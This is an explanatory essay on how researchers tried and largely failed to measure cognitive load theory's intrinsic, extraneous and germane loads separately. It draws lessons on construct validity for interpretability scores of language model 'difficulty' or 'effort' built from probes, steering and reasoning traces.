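# What interpretability can learn from the failed measurement of cognitive load types

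## Cognitive load, measurement, and how researchers look inside language models

The Australian educational psychologist John Sweller began developing cognitive load theory, a theory of learning and teaching, in the 1980s. Its central idea is that people learn badly when a task demands more than their working memory can hold. By the late 1990s, Sweller and his collaborators had divided this demand, called cognitive load, into three types. Other researchers then spent about two decades trying to measure the three types separately, mostly with questionnaires, but had difficulty doing so. The theory's founders eventually redefined one type, germane load, so that it no longer adds to the total.

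Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Some interpretability researchers now publish scores for a language model's "load", "difficulty", "effort" or "deliberation". These scores may or may not measure what their names suggest. The history of the cognitive load types is a fairly detailed record of how such a mismatch can happen.

### Working memory and one line of algebra

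Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, and its capacity is small. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 1998) puts it at about seven items when a person only has to hold them, and two or three when the person has to compare, combine or otherwise work on them. Long-term memory has no comparable limit. It stores knowledge as schemas, which are bodies of knowledge that a person can treat as single items. An adult's schema for "restaurant" includes food, money, furniture and much else, but counts as only one item in working memory.

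The best-known evidence comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grand masters put most of the pieces back correctly, and weaker players managed far fewer. When William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test with random arrangements of pieces, the experts' advantage disappeared. So the advantage came from having learned thousands of positions, not from a larger working memory. A familiar position takes up very little working memory.

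One consequence is that nobody can say how complex a piece of material is without saying who is learning it. Sweller (1994), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, showed this with a student who is learning to turn a/b = c into a = cb. He counted five things that the student has to keep in mind together:

1. Multiplying the left side by b gives ab/b.
2. The right side needs the same treatment, which gives cb.
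3. The equation is now ab/b = cb.
4. The two b's on the left cancel and leave a.
5. The equation is now a = cb.

Each step is easy but more or less pointless on its own, and the student has to see all five at once to understand why the b "moves across". In the theory, element interactivity is the number of pieces of information that someone must hold in mind together, given what they already know. It is five for this student, but one for an adult who did years of algebra at school and knows the whole procedure as a single schema. It is six for a beginner who does not yet know that multiplying a/b by b gives ab/b, because the first step then splits in two.

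Element interactivity also differs from ordinary difficulty. The long list of chemical symbols can take weeks to learn, but its element interactivity is only one, because a student can learn that Fe means iron without thinking about copper.

Sweller acknowledged that interacting elements can't be counted independently of the learner, so researchers have to assume a level of knowledge before counting. Element interactivity is probably the best-defined quantity in cognitive load theory, and even it depends on a guess about what the learner already knows.

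### Three loads and their sum

Extraneous load came first. It is caused by how a teacher or textbook presents the material, and it does nothing for learning. A typical case is a geometry diagram with the proof printed underneath. The reader has to keep "angle DBE" in mind while looking back and forth between text and picture, which the geometry itself does not require. In many experiments, Sweller and others removed this kind of load, for instance by writing the steps of the proof into the diagram, and students learned faster and scored better on later tests.

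Then some of these improvements failed to appear. Kalyuga (2011), in *Cognitive Load Theory*, traces the second type of load to those failures, in which better presentation helped with complex material but made no difference with simple material. Intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material for a given learner, explained the pattern. If the material leaves most of working memory free, a clumsy layout can waste some of that capacity without harming learning. Element interactivity determines intrinsic load, and in the 1990s the theory's founders held that a teacher could change it only by setting a simpler task.

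In 1998, Sweller and colleagues added germane load, a type of load that was good for the learner, and defined it as the effort that contributes to building schemas. According to Kalyuga, they were responding to a problem in the theory rather than to a puzzling result. Theorists had been treating both existing types of load as things to reduce, which had begun to look odd because learning anything complicated takes mental work. Sweller and colleagues gave the example of a student who skips over the worked solutions in a textbook. A teacher who asks questions about the solutions, or leaves gaps in them for the student to fill, makes the student do more useful work.

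As the theory stood after 1998, then, the three loads added up, and learning required the sum to fit:

intrinsic load + extraneous load + germane load ≤ working memory capacity

Paas, Renkl and Sweller (2003), in *Cognitive Load Theory and Instructional Design*, described intrinsic load as a base that only new learning or an easier task can reduce. The remaining capacity is available for extraneous and germane load, so a teacher who cuts extraneous load makes room for germane load. The practical advice was therefore to eliminate the first and encourage the second.

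Nobody could have calculated the sum in the inequality, because addition needs a common unit. Intrinsic load had something close to a unit, the interacting element, but the 1998 definitions describe extraneous and germane load as effort. In a follow-up, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) recalled that they had originally thought element interactivity mattered only for intrinsic load.

A measure of total load would not have been enough to test the scheme, either. If a redesigned lesson lowers extraneous load by two units and raises germane load by two, the total is the same as for the original lesson. To check that there were three loads, researchers needed three measures, and two of these had to distinguish extraneous from germane load, which have very similar definitions. Both consist of effort and depend on the instruction, but they differ in whether the effort helps the student learn.

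### Constructs, proxies and thermometers

Psychologists call cognitive load a construct, a quantity that nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to infer it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who had human traits such as anxiety in mind, defined a construct in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume shows up in their test performance. A proxy is an observable number that stands in for the construct. For cognitive load, it might be a student's rating of how hard a task felt, the student's pupil size, or a test score.

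A proxy can fail to track its construct even in ordinary situations. Sweller and colleagues pointed out that a student given a harder task may try harder and get the same mark as before. Anyone who used the mark as a proxy for load would conclude that the load had not changed.

Temperature was once in a similar position, and Cronbach and Meehl used it to show how people can come to trust a proxy. People first noticed that some things feel hotter than others. They then found that the length of a column of mercury went along with felt warmth, that different observers read it the same way, and that it gave more regular results than touch did (samples of one substance melted at nearly the same reading every time). Eventually physicists had a theory of moving particles that explained why mercury expands when it gets hot. By then people trusted thermometers over their sense of touch.

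Convergent validity is the evidence that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct and responds to what should change it. Thermometers made with different liquids ought to agree, for example. Hasok Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, gives a comparison in which they do so only in part:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
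| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree perfectly at the top and bottom of the table because their makers marked each tube at the freezing and boiling points of water, so that agreement is not evidence that they are accurate. The readings in between are informative because nobody fixed them in advance, and there the water thermometer is far off. Similarly, when the makers of a score fit it to known cases, its success on those cases is not evidence that it is valid, because they built it to succeed there.

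Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not track constructs it is supposed to differ from. The earliest air thermometers, from around 1600, lacked it. Each had a glass bulb of air above a tube of liquid, and the tube's lower end stood in an open dish. When the air in the bulb warmed, it expanded and pushed the liquid down, but the liquid also moved when the weather changed the atmospheric pressure. Someone who checked the instrument only against how warm it felt could have missed this problem for years.

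Campbell and Fiske (1959) paired the two requirements in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that a test can fail because it correlates too strongly with a test of something else. Their classic case was a test of "social intelligence" that Robert L. Thorndike had examined in 1936. Its sense-of-humour questions correlated at 0.30 and 0.31 with two other parts of the same test, but at 0.48 with the comprehension questions in a test of general mental alertness (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). There was therefore little reason to call what the questions measured social intelligence.

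Campbell and Fiske also warned that two measures can agree because they share a method. In a 1930s study of rats, hunger and thirst scores from an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each score correlated with a repeat of the same test. Hunger scores from the wheel and from an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48. A good part of what the wheel measured seems to have come from the apparatus itself rather than from the rats' hunger or thirst.

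### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next in a sequence. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next token.

The computation runs through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes a list of numbers for each token and turns it into a new list. The list for a token after a given layer is called a hidden state, and in a large model it is thousands of numbers long. Researchers who have the model on their own machines can record all of these numbers, though a single one rarely means anything a person could recognise. They can also apply the model's last step, which turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities, to a hidden state from a middle layer. This gives a rough picture of what the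 model would predict if the computation stopped there.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a label from a larger model's hidden states. To build one for difficulty, they might run a few thousand mathematics problems through a language model, save one hidden state h per problem, and give each problem a difficulty rating. They then look for weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b close to the rating. If the probe also works on new problems, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the rating, but the model may not use that information. Hard problems may also be longer or come from different textbooks, so the probe could be detecting length or style instead of difficulty, which is the same problem the air thermometer had.

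Steering is one way to address the first of these. Researchers choose a direction v, often by subtracting the average hidden state for one set of prompts from the average for another. While the model runs, they add a multiple of v to each hidden state h, giving h + αv. If the output changes, the direction has some causal influence on what the model does, which a probe alone cannot establish. It is still not obvious what to call the direction. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a model, so careful experimenters compare v with random directions of the same size.

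Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Unlike a hidden state, the trace is ordinary text, so anyone who has all of it can read it and count its tokens. It reads like a person thinking aloud, but it may not fully reflect the computation that produces the answer. For example, a trace can include the sentence "let me check that again" even if no checking follows.

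Interpretability researchers have far better access to language models than educational psychologists have to students. They can record every hidden state, repeat a run exactly and change one component at a time. But they can't read effort or difficulty directly from the resulting numbers. They have to argue that the numbers reflect either one, just as psychologists had to argue that questionnaire answers reflected germane load. Both fields use indirect signals to infer a quantity that nobody can see, and both name it with a word from everyday mental life.

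"Load" made sense in cognitive load theory because working memory is limited, so a score for a model's load needs some account of what limited capacity is being filled. People also act on these labels. Teachers are advised to reduce extraneous load and increase germane load, but they can use that advice only if they can tell which one has gone up. Similarly, a developer who gives a model more computation whenever a "difficulty" score rises is assuming that the score distinguishes difficulty from other properties, such as the length of the question. If the score actually tracks length, the extra computation goes to long questions, whether or not they are difficult.

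## Attempts to measure the three loads separately

Much of the early research on cognitive load inferred load from test scores instead of measuring it directly. Researchers gave two groups of students different versions of a lesson, tested everyone afterwards, and concluded that the group with the lower marks must have had too much load. The psychologist Richard Mayer and his colleagues, who had argued this way, conceded in 2002 that direct measures would have made their case more compelling. But the educational researcher Ton de Jong reviewed the field's most cited articles in 2010 and found many problems with the direct measures too.

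### A single rating of mental effort

Fred Paas published the first widely used measure in 1992, in a study of students learning statistics. After each problem, the students rated how much mental effort they had put in, from 1 ("very, very low mental effort") to 9 ("very, very high mental effort"). The scale needs no equipment and takes a few seconds, and it is still the most popular measure in the field.

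In 1994 Paas, van Merriënboer and Adam published evidence that the scale was reliable. Their main statistic, Cronbach's alpha, approaches 1 when people's answers to several questions rise and fall together. It was 0.90 in one experiment and 0.82 in another. De Jong was not persuaded. A high alpha here means that students who reported a lot of effort on one problem also reported a lot on the others. But in cognitive load theory, effort depends partly on how well a problem fits a student's knowledge, so students who struggle with one problem may find the next one easy. Some of the agreement could also come from students who tend to give high ratings regardless of the problem.

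De Jong also noticed that Paas's groups reported the same effort during practice, although they practised in different ways and the theory predicted that their effort would differ. The 1994 paper did not compare the ratings with any other measure of load, so it contained no evidence of convergent validity.

Later researchers changed the number of points on the scale to five, seven, ten or a hundred. Many asked about difficulty instead of effort, although a student who gives up on an impossible problem after ten seconds could truthfully rate its difficulty at 9 and her effort at 2. Tamara van Gog and Paas acknowledged in 2008 that the two wordings can lead to opposite results. Many researchers also moved the question from the end of each problem to the end of the session, and it is unclear whether a 5 after five minutes of work means the same as a 5 after ten.

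The ratings have no fixed meaning either. De Jong compared two experiments that used seven-point scales. The students who learned best in Pollock and colleagues' experiment gave ratings of about 3, while the students who learned worst in Kablan and Erden's gave ratings of about 2.5. This is a problem for a theory about overload, because nobody knows which rating corresponds to the limit. If one group reports 4 and another reports 6, both groups or neither may have been overloaded.

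The ratings also don't follow learning very closely. De Jong listed 14 studies in which groups learned different amounts but reported the same load, and two in which they reported different loads but learned the same amount. The researchers often blamed something external, such as motivation, but he complained that they never questioned the scale. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, found only an indirect link between perceived effort and learning. People who feel they are working hard judge that they are learning less, and those judgements correlate with lower test results.

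Wouters and colleagues offered a more interesting explanation for one of these mismatches. One version of their lesson may have produced high extraneous and low germane load, and the other the reverse, so that the totals were equal. This is possible, and the three-load theory even gives reason to expect it. But the same explanation is available whenever a predicted difference fails to appear, and no rating of total effort could disprove it.

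### Combining effort with performance

In 1993 Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer combined the effort rating with the test score. Two students with the same mark may have worked very differently for it, and the one who got there with less effort has presumably learned the material better. In the form that most later authors use, their formula for efficiency is

E = (zP − zR) / √2

P is performance on the test and R is the effort rating. The z means the researcher has standardised each one by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). This puts both on the same scale, with 0 as the average. On a graph with zR along the bottom and zP up the side, E is the distance from the diagonal line where the two are equal, which is where the √2 comes from. E is positive above the line.

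Suppose that the average mark is 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the average effort rating is 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Five groups of students might then look like this:

| Group | Mark | Effort | zP | zR | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 60 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.71 |

Groups 1 and 3 have identical efficiency, even though Group 1 worked hard and did well while Group 3 hardly tried and did badly. Groups 4 and 5 also have equal efficiency, though one learned more and the other worked less. Moreno and Valdez encountered this problem in 2005. They expected students who had to order a set of pictures to learn more, and to report more load, than students who received the pictures already in order, and they pointed out that these two effects might leave the groups with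 about the same efficiency.

Germane load is the hardest to detect with the efficiency score E, which compares standardized performance (zP) with standardized effort ratings (zR). More germane load should raise both, and if they rise equally, E doesn't change. Extraneous load should lower E by raising effort and lowering marks, but harder material has the same effect.

Researchers also used the formula for different purposes, sometimes without noticing. Paas and van Merriënboer used effort ratings from the test, where a low rating suggests that students can use their knowledge easily. Van Gog and Paas (2008) found that most later studies had used ratings from the lesson, where a low rating might mean that the explanation was clear or that the student was bored. Tindall-Ford and colleagues (1997) swapped performance and effort when they printed the formula, so that working harder for lower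 marks would count as efficient.

### Secondary tasks and pupil size

A secondary task measures load without relying on students to notice and report their own mental state, as ratings do. While studying a lesson on a screen, the student might also have to press a key whenever the background changes colour, or keep tapping a foot in a steady rhythm. The lesson and the extra task use the same working memory, so a slow reaction or an uneven rhythm suggests that the lesson is leaving less of it free. Unlike a questionnaire at the end of the session, this method measures load as it occurs.

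But the reaction time depends on how much capacity is left, not on what has used up the rest. If students take 600 milliseconds to notice a colour change instead of their usual 450, the topic may be complicated (intrinsic load), the diagram may be badly labelled (extraneous load), or they may be busy explaining the material to themselves (germane load). Each would slow the reaction in the same way. The extra task also adds some load of its own, and it disrupts people with a small working memory more than people with a large one.

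Pupil size has the same limitation. Pupils widen when people think hard, and a camera can follow them continuously without giving the student anything extra to do. They also widen in dim light and when people are excited, and van Gerven and colleagues (2004) found that they respond less to changes in workload in older people. Even a perfect pupil measurement would only be a second reading of the total. (DeLeeuw and Mayer tried to get around this in 2008 by matching a different measure to each load.)

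Experimenters can sometimes isolate one load by holding the others constant. If two groups of similar students learn the same material from different layouts, a difference in total load should come from extraneous load. If the layout stays the same and the material gets harder, the difference should come from intrinsic load. Kalyuga accepts this reasoning for extraneous and intrinsic load but argues that it cannot work for germane load. To raise germane load, a teacher has to give students an extra task, such as explaining each step of a solution, and this also raises intrinsic load because it gives them new information to keep in mind.

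The extraneous case is not entirely safe either, since a better layout may also raise germane load and leave the total unchanged.

### The same scale for different loads

By 2011 enough scales were in use for Kalyuga to compare them, and the comparison does not inspire much confidence, because researchers had used difficulty ratings to measure all three loads. DeLeeuw and Mayer measured germane load by asking how difficult it was to learn. Schwonke and colleagues used the same kind of rating for extraneous load, as Kalyuga and two co-authors had in 1998. Paul Ayres measured intrinsic load with ratings of the difficulty of steps in algebra problems. Gerjets and colleagues (2009) used differently worded difficulty ratings for intrinsic and extraneous load. They measured germane load by asking about mental effort, which Paas had used to measure total load.

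Ayres varied the complexity of the steps and kept the presentation the same, so it was reasonable to interpret his ratings as intrinsic load. Kalyuga's own study varied the presentation of the same material, so its ratings could reasonably be interpreted as extraneous load. But in both cases the name of the load comes from the experiment's design. The students were probably rating something like overall difficulty each time, and such ratings aren't evidence that several loads exist.

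Other researchers asked the same students about each load separately. Cierniak, Scheiter and Gerjets (2009) used three questions:

- "How difficult was the learning content for you?" (intrinsic load)
- "How difficult was it for you to learn with the material?" (extraneous load)
- "How much did you concentrate during learning?" (germane load)

The answers correlated positively, and Cierniak and her colleagues noted that the questions might have measured similar loads rather than different ones. Someone who has just struggled through a text on kidney function, for example, may not know whether the difficulty came from the subject or from the writing.

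In 2004 and 2006 Gerjets and colleagues adapted questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire often used outside education. Students rated how much activity the task required (for intrinsic load), how hard they had to work to understand the contents (germane) and how much effort it took to find their way around the learning environment (extraneous). Some of the same researchers later acknowledged that the navigation question might work but that students could not tell the intrinsic and germane questions apart. Kalyuga thought the definitions of those two loads overlapped.

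### Ten statements about a statistics lecture

Leppink, Paas and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an instrument for measuring different types of cognitive load*, tried to improve on earlier attempts by using several statements for each load. Students rated ten statements from 0 ("not at all the case") to 10 ("completely the case"). Three statements, for intrinsic load, were about the complexity of the topics, formulas and concepts. Three, for extraneous load, were about the teaching, for example "The instructions and/or explanations during the activity were very unclear". The four for germane load were about the result of the activity, for example "The activity really enhanced my understanding of the topic(s) covered".

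Leppink and colleagues first tested the questionnaire at the end of a two-hour statistics lecture for 56 PhD students. They analysed the answers with a form of factor analysis, which sorts statements into groups, called factors, according to how the answers correlate. A statement's "loading" on a factor measures how closely it follows the rest of the group, and is normally at most 1. The ten statements fell into the three intended groups, each with a loading of at least 0.63 on its own factor and no more than 0.40 on any other. The same three groups appeared in lectures for 171, 136 and 148 undergraduates, which is a fairly strong result for such a short questionnaire.

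The 171 students had also answered four older questions, which fitted the three factors poorly. If Paas's effort rating measures total load, it should be related to all three factors, but its loadings were 0.26 for intrinsic, 0.00 for extraneous and 0.35 for germane load. Cierniak's question for extraneous load had a loading of 0.42 on the extraneous factor, and her question about concentration had one of 0.48 on the germane factor, while most of the new statements had loadings above 0.7. Ayres's difficulty rating did better, at 0.62 on the intrinsic factor, but it was also related to the extraneous factor. The old and new measures of supposedly the same loads therefore agreed only weakly, and Leppink and colleagues said they could not tell from their data which were better.

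The relations between the factors were also unstable:

| Lecture topic | Students | Intrinsic and extraneous | Intrinsic and germane | Extraneous and germane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and analysis of variance | 56 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.31 |
| Analysis of variance | 171 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 136 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.56 |
| Hypothesis testing | 148 | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

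In one lecture, students who found the topic complex tended to say they had learned more, and in another, on logistic regression, they tended to say they had learned less. This may be because, as Leppink and colleagues suggested, very easy and very hard material could both leave students with little germane load, or because the lectures had different teachers and audiences. But the students who found the logistic regression lecture complex may also just have got lost.

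A small experiment with 58 first-year students tested the questionnaire more rigorously. Each student studied a probability problem explained once in words and once in formulas with unfamiliar notation. Some read the words first, and others the formulas. As the theory predicts, students who already knew more about probability gave lower intrinsic ratings, and the formulas got a higher average extraneous rating from students who saw them first (4.7) than from students who had already read the explanation in words (2.2). The germane ratings were less convincing, because students who read the explanation in words second rated it higher for germane load than those who read it first, but did not do significantly better on the final test.

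A year later, in *Effects of pairs of problems and examples on task performance*, Leppink, Paas and colleagues (2014) found a similar three-factor pattern among 108 language learners and 174 students at a statistics lecture. High ratings for intrinsic and extraneous load went with lower marks in the statistics exam. They then tried a slightly modified questionnaire on 74 students learning to apply Bayes' theorem. This time they concluded only that it could help distinguish intrinsic from extraneous load. The third group of statements remained, but they now doubted that it represented germane load, and they took their findings as support for redefining the concept.

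### Students who know the theory and students who don't

Students who confuse the loads could be taught the difference. Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017) tried this in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments Measuring Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load*. They gave 48 students a half-hour introduction to cognitive load theory and a booklet to consult, then asked them to rate intrinsic, extraneous and germane load by name. Another 49 students, the "naive" raters, got no introduction and answered seven questions in everyday language, such as whether the task was very complex.

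Everyone rated the same 24 tasks and scenarios, which Klepsch and colleagues had designed to be high or low in one load. To vary intrinsic load, they used puzzles about days of the week with fewer or more steps. To vary extraneous load, they put a text either inside a picture or separate from it. For germane load, students imagined situations such as a class in which the teacher stops every 20 minutes so that everyone can think of examples.

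Both groups rated intrinsic and extraneous load higher on the tasks meant to have more of them. For germane load, the informed students' ratings averaged 2.57 out of 7 on the low tasks and 5.15 on the high ones. The naive students' ratings averaged 4.68 and 4.88, which is no real difference. The naive students' answers to all seven questions together had an alpha of 0.86, as high as for the intrinsic questions alone, which suggests that they were largely reporting one thing.

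The informed ratings look much better, but the rating procedure probably produced part of that success. The students had just seen examples of how a lesson can vary each load, and they had the definitions in front of them. They could recognise that a pause for thinking of examples is meant to produce germane load and rate that load highly without feeling any. Similarly, the agreement between Chang's thermometers at 0 and 100 degrees was uninformative because they had been calibrated at those two points.

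For a second study, Klepsch and colleagues rewrote the germane questions to ask whether students had tried to understand, for instance by making an effort to grasp the overall context. Between 65 and 95 naive students rated each of 17 online tasks. This time the germane ratings differed, at 3.44 for tasks low in germane load and 3.75 for tasks high in it. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, compared with roughly three quarters for intrinsic load and nearly one for extraneous load.

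Klepsch and colleagues also compared statistical models of the answers, using a score that penalises complexity and for which lower is better. A single-load model scored 2,185, far worse than the three-load model's 845. A model that combined intrinsic and germane load into one productive load, with an adjustment for the wording of the intrinsic questions, scored 862. Klepsch and colleagues preferred three loads for measurement but accepted that the results also supported the newer two-load theory.

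### Sixty-seven experiments

Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues (2022) pooled data from 67 experiments with 7,413 participants in *A Systematic Meta-analysis of the Reliability and Validity of Subjective Cognitive Load Questionnaires*. The experiments used one or more of four questionnaires: the two by Leppink and colleagues, the naive version by Klepsch and colleagues, and an older one by Eysink and colleagues (2009). All four were reasonably reliable. The average alpha was 0.82 for intrinsic load, 0.77 for extraneous load and 0.86 for germane load, so participants tended to give similar answers to statements about the same load.

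The correlations between the loads are more revealing. The last column of this table gives the correlation between germane load and tests of how much students remembered:

| Questionnaire | Intrinsic and extraneous | Intrinsic and germane | Extraneous and germane | Germane and memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eysink and colleagues, 2009 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| Leppink and colleagues, 2013 | 0.30 | −0.09 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
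| Leppink and colleagues, 2014 | 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Klepsch and colleagues, 2017 | 0.40 | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.22 |

(The germane figures for the 2014 questionnaire come from only two experiments.)

Higher germane load scores were associated with more learning on two of the questionnaires and with less learning on the oldest one. Much of this difference comes from the wording, because the three questionnaires used the same label for different questions. The oldest, by Eysink and colleagues, asked how easy or difficult the material was to understand, so a high "germane" score meant that the student had found it hard. Of the later two, one asked whether students had understood more, and the other asked whether they had tried to understand.

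Intrinsic and extraneous load correlated positively on every questionnaire. Krieglstein and colleagues concluded that the questionnaires lack sufficient discriminant validity because students can't completely separate the two loads. That seems right, but the overlap is only partial. The scales have alphas of about 0.82 and 0.77, so they would correlate at about 0.8 if they measured exactly the same thing, but the observed correlations range from 0.30 to 0.53. Some of the correlation may also reflect a real relationship between the loads, since complicated material is harder to present clearly.

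Krieglstein and colleagues nonetheless leaned towards three loads. If germane load were intrinsic load under another name, the two should correlate strongly, but on the 2013 questionnaire they did not correlate at all. This is a fair argument against treating the two sets of questions as interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence that the loads themselves differ, because the germane questions in that version are about how much students thought they had learned.

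The same group published its own questionnaire in 2023, and its members have kept finding problems with self-reports. In *The distorting influence of primacy effects*, Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues (2025) warn that what students encounter first can distort the load they report.

### Three factors and three loads

The defenders of three loads have real evidence. Leppink's statements formed three groups in every lecture, three factors gave the best fit to Klepsch's second study, and Zavgorodniaia and colleagues found strong support for three in 2020. In the same year, however, Jiang and Kalyuga found that a model with only intrinsic and extraneous load was suitable. If students had answered every question from a single feeling of being overwhelmed, separate factors would not have appeared.

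However, a factor is only a group of questions that people answer in similar ways. On the 2013 questionnaire, students say whether the topic was complex, whether the explanations were unclear and whether they learned a lot. A student can hold any combination of these opinions. An ordinary course evaluation form has similar questions and might well produce the same three factors, but that would not show that working memory contains three kinds of load.

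The three are loads in the theory's sense only if they compete for the same limited capacity. If they do, then once a lesson fills a student's working memory, an increase in one load should leave less room for another, and learning should break down at some particular total. A factor analysis of ratings can't test either prediction, because the calculation has no term for capacity. It also usually compares students at the same lecture, who may differ in confidence or mood, whereas the theory is about what happens to a student when the lesson changes.

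The number of factors also depends on which questions are asked. Adding three versions of "the room was too cold" would probably produce another factor. Conversely, *Rethinking Cognitive Load* (Patterson, 2025), a University of Memphis master's thesis on students solving algebra problems, removed the germane questions from the 2013 Leppink and 2023 Krieglstein questionnaires, and a two-factor structure then held up for both. This is evidence that people answer intrinsic and extraneous questions differently, but it doesn't count against a third load, because the questions that could have formed a third factor were gone.

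Patterson's students either studied worked examples or practised on their own, and the two groups reported similar loads. The theory usually predicts less extraneous load with worked examples, at least for beginners. But the groups also learned about the same amount, so the difference in teaching may have been too small to test the questionnaires properly.

### How far the measurement failed

Attempts to measure intrinsic load have had some success. Ratings of it rise when researchers make a task more complex and are somewhat lower among students who already know the subject, and higher ratings are associated with lower exam marks. Students are probably rating how complex the material seemed to them. This is different from the number of interacting elements, but it is related to it and often good enough for comparing two lessons.

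Students notice bad presentation, which is the source of extraneous load, and in Klepsch's second study their ratings changed more in response to it than to anything else. But students partly confuse bad presentation with complexity, so a high extraneous load score from a single lesson is hard to interpret. If two groups learn the same material and one reports much higher extraneous load, it is reasonable to suspect the presentation.

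The attempt to measure the three loads as parts of a total failed, because the three scores, each from 0 to 10, still have no common unit. De Jong's objection about overload also still stands, because no score on these questionnaires is known to indicate that working memory is full.

The attempt to measure germane load can fairly be called a failure. Its correlations with the other loads and with learning change sign from one questionnaire to another, and untrained students could not detect it until Klepsch and colleagues rewrote the questions. The rewritten questions may well measure how hard students try to understand. But that effort is a use of working memory, whereas the other two loads are demands that the material and its presentation place on it.

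## Why germane load was redefined

After so much trouble measuring germane load, researchers might have concluded that they needed better questions. In 2011 Kalyuga, who had used the concept in his own work, argued that the concept itself was at fault. Sweller had come to a similar view and had published a new definition the year before. Kalyuga's case rests on four premises:

1. The theory's founders added germane load for theoretical reasons. No experimental result required it.
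2. The definition of germane load overlaps with the definition of intrinsic load, so the same mental work counts as both.
3. Nobody can raise or lower germane load while keeping intrinsic load the same.
4. Explanations that use germane load run in a circle. Students learn more because germane load rose, and the load counts as germane because students learned more.

He concluded that researchers should either drop germane load or redefine it as something other than a load. The first premise is the least damaging, since a concept can start as pure theory and still prove useful. The fourth is the most serious, because no student results could disprove a circular explanation.

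### Results that needed a third load

Intrinsic load had explained why better layouts helped with complex material and not with simple material. Kalyuga could find no comparable finding that germane load explained, and no study in which researchers had used it to predict the results. Most of the teaching methods credited to germane load had come from elsewhere. In 1989, for example, nine years before the concept was introduced, Michelene Chi and colleagues had described how students explain worked solutions to themselves.

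The best candidate for a result that can't be explained without germane load comes from varied practice. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues described a finding that students who practised on problems with different surface stories reported more load than students whose problems had similar ones, but did better on transfer tests, which use new kinds of problem. This is odd if load is bad for learning, so they explained it by saying that the extra load must have been germane.

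De Jong objected to this in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (2009; in print 2010). The explanation came after the result, and he saw no reason why building a correct schema should take more working memory than building a wrong one. Students who are bad at finding the common pattern may well find the search more taxing than those who are good at it. The finding was also not very stable. When de Croock and colleagues (1998) taught people to troubleshoot a distillery system, the varied group again did better on transfer problems but did not report more load.

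Even when load and learning rise together, intrinsic and extraneous load are enough to explain it. Someone who compares examples with different stories has to keep the earlier example, the current one and their common pattern in mind at once, so there are more interacting elements. The founders eventually accepted this, and in 2019 Sweller and colleagues attributed the benefit of varied practice to a change in intrinsic load. This explanation had been hard for them to see when they thought intrinsic load was more or less fixed. So the first premise is roughly right, although germane load did explain some things for people who held that earlier view.

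### The overlap with intrinsic load

De Jong pointed out that material puts no load on a student until the student starts relating its elements to each other. Relating elements is also how a student builds a schema, so if intrinsic and germane load are both mental processes, it is hard to say where one stops and the other starts. Treating intrinsic load as a property of the material and germane load as a property of the student would separate them, but then it would make no sense to add them together. De Jong also noticed that Sweller's publications from 1988 to 1991 had mentioned only extraneous load and the load of learning itself.

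In *A reconsideration of cognitive load theory*, Schnotz and Kürschner (2007) tried to distinguish intrinsic from germane load more carefully by separating performing a task from learning from it. They defined intrinsic load as the minimum needed to carry out the task, and germane load as the additional load when someone deliberately looks for patterns or applies a learning strategy. If the task is too hard, the student fails and learns nothing. If it is too easy, she succeeds but learns little except to do it faster. The distinction clearly has some merit, since a driver can follow a satnav to the same address ten times and still not know the way.

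Kalyuga replied that almost every task in a classroom is a learning task. A teacher sets "Solve 3x = 4" so that pupils will work out a rule or get quicker at using one, even though the task looks like pure performance. Sweller's original definition of element interactivity was already about what a student has to learn together. A beginner who only wants the answer might find it by trial and error, which involves different elements from the steps in a worked solution.

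This reply shows that Schnotz and Kürschner had changed the meaning of intrinsic load, but it doesn't show that performing and learning are the same. Kalyuga's better argument is about time. People lose almost all new information from working memory within about 20 seconds unless they rehearse it, so the load on working memory can change a lot in a few seconds. A student may spend half an hour "looking for patterns", but at any one moment she is comparing a step with the last one or connecting it to a rule. Kalyuga argued that every such operation serves some learning goal and is therefore part of intrinsic load. An observer who could watch her working memory for five seconds would see her connect two elements, but couldn't tell whether the load was intrinsic or germane.

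Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning has a similar division. In its later versions, essential processing gets the relevant words and pictures into working memory, and by itself produces only rote learning. Generative processing, which depends on motivation, organises them and connects them to what the student already knows. A student who does both kinds of processing can solve new problems as well as remember the material. Mayer matched essential processing to intrinsic load and generative processing to germane load.

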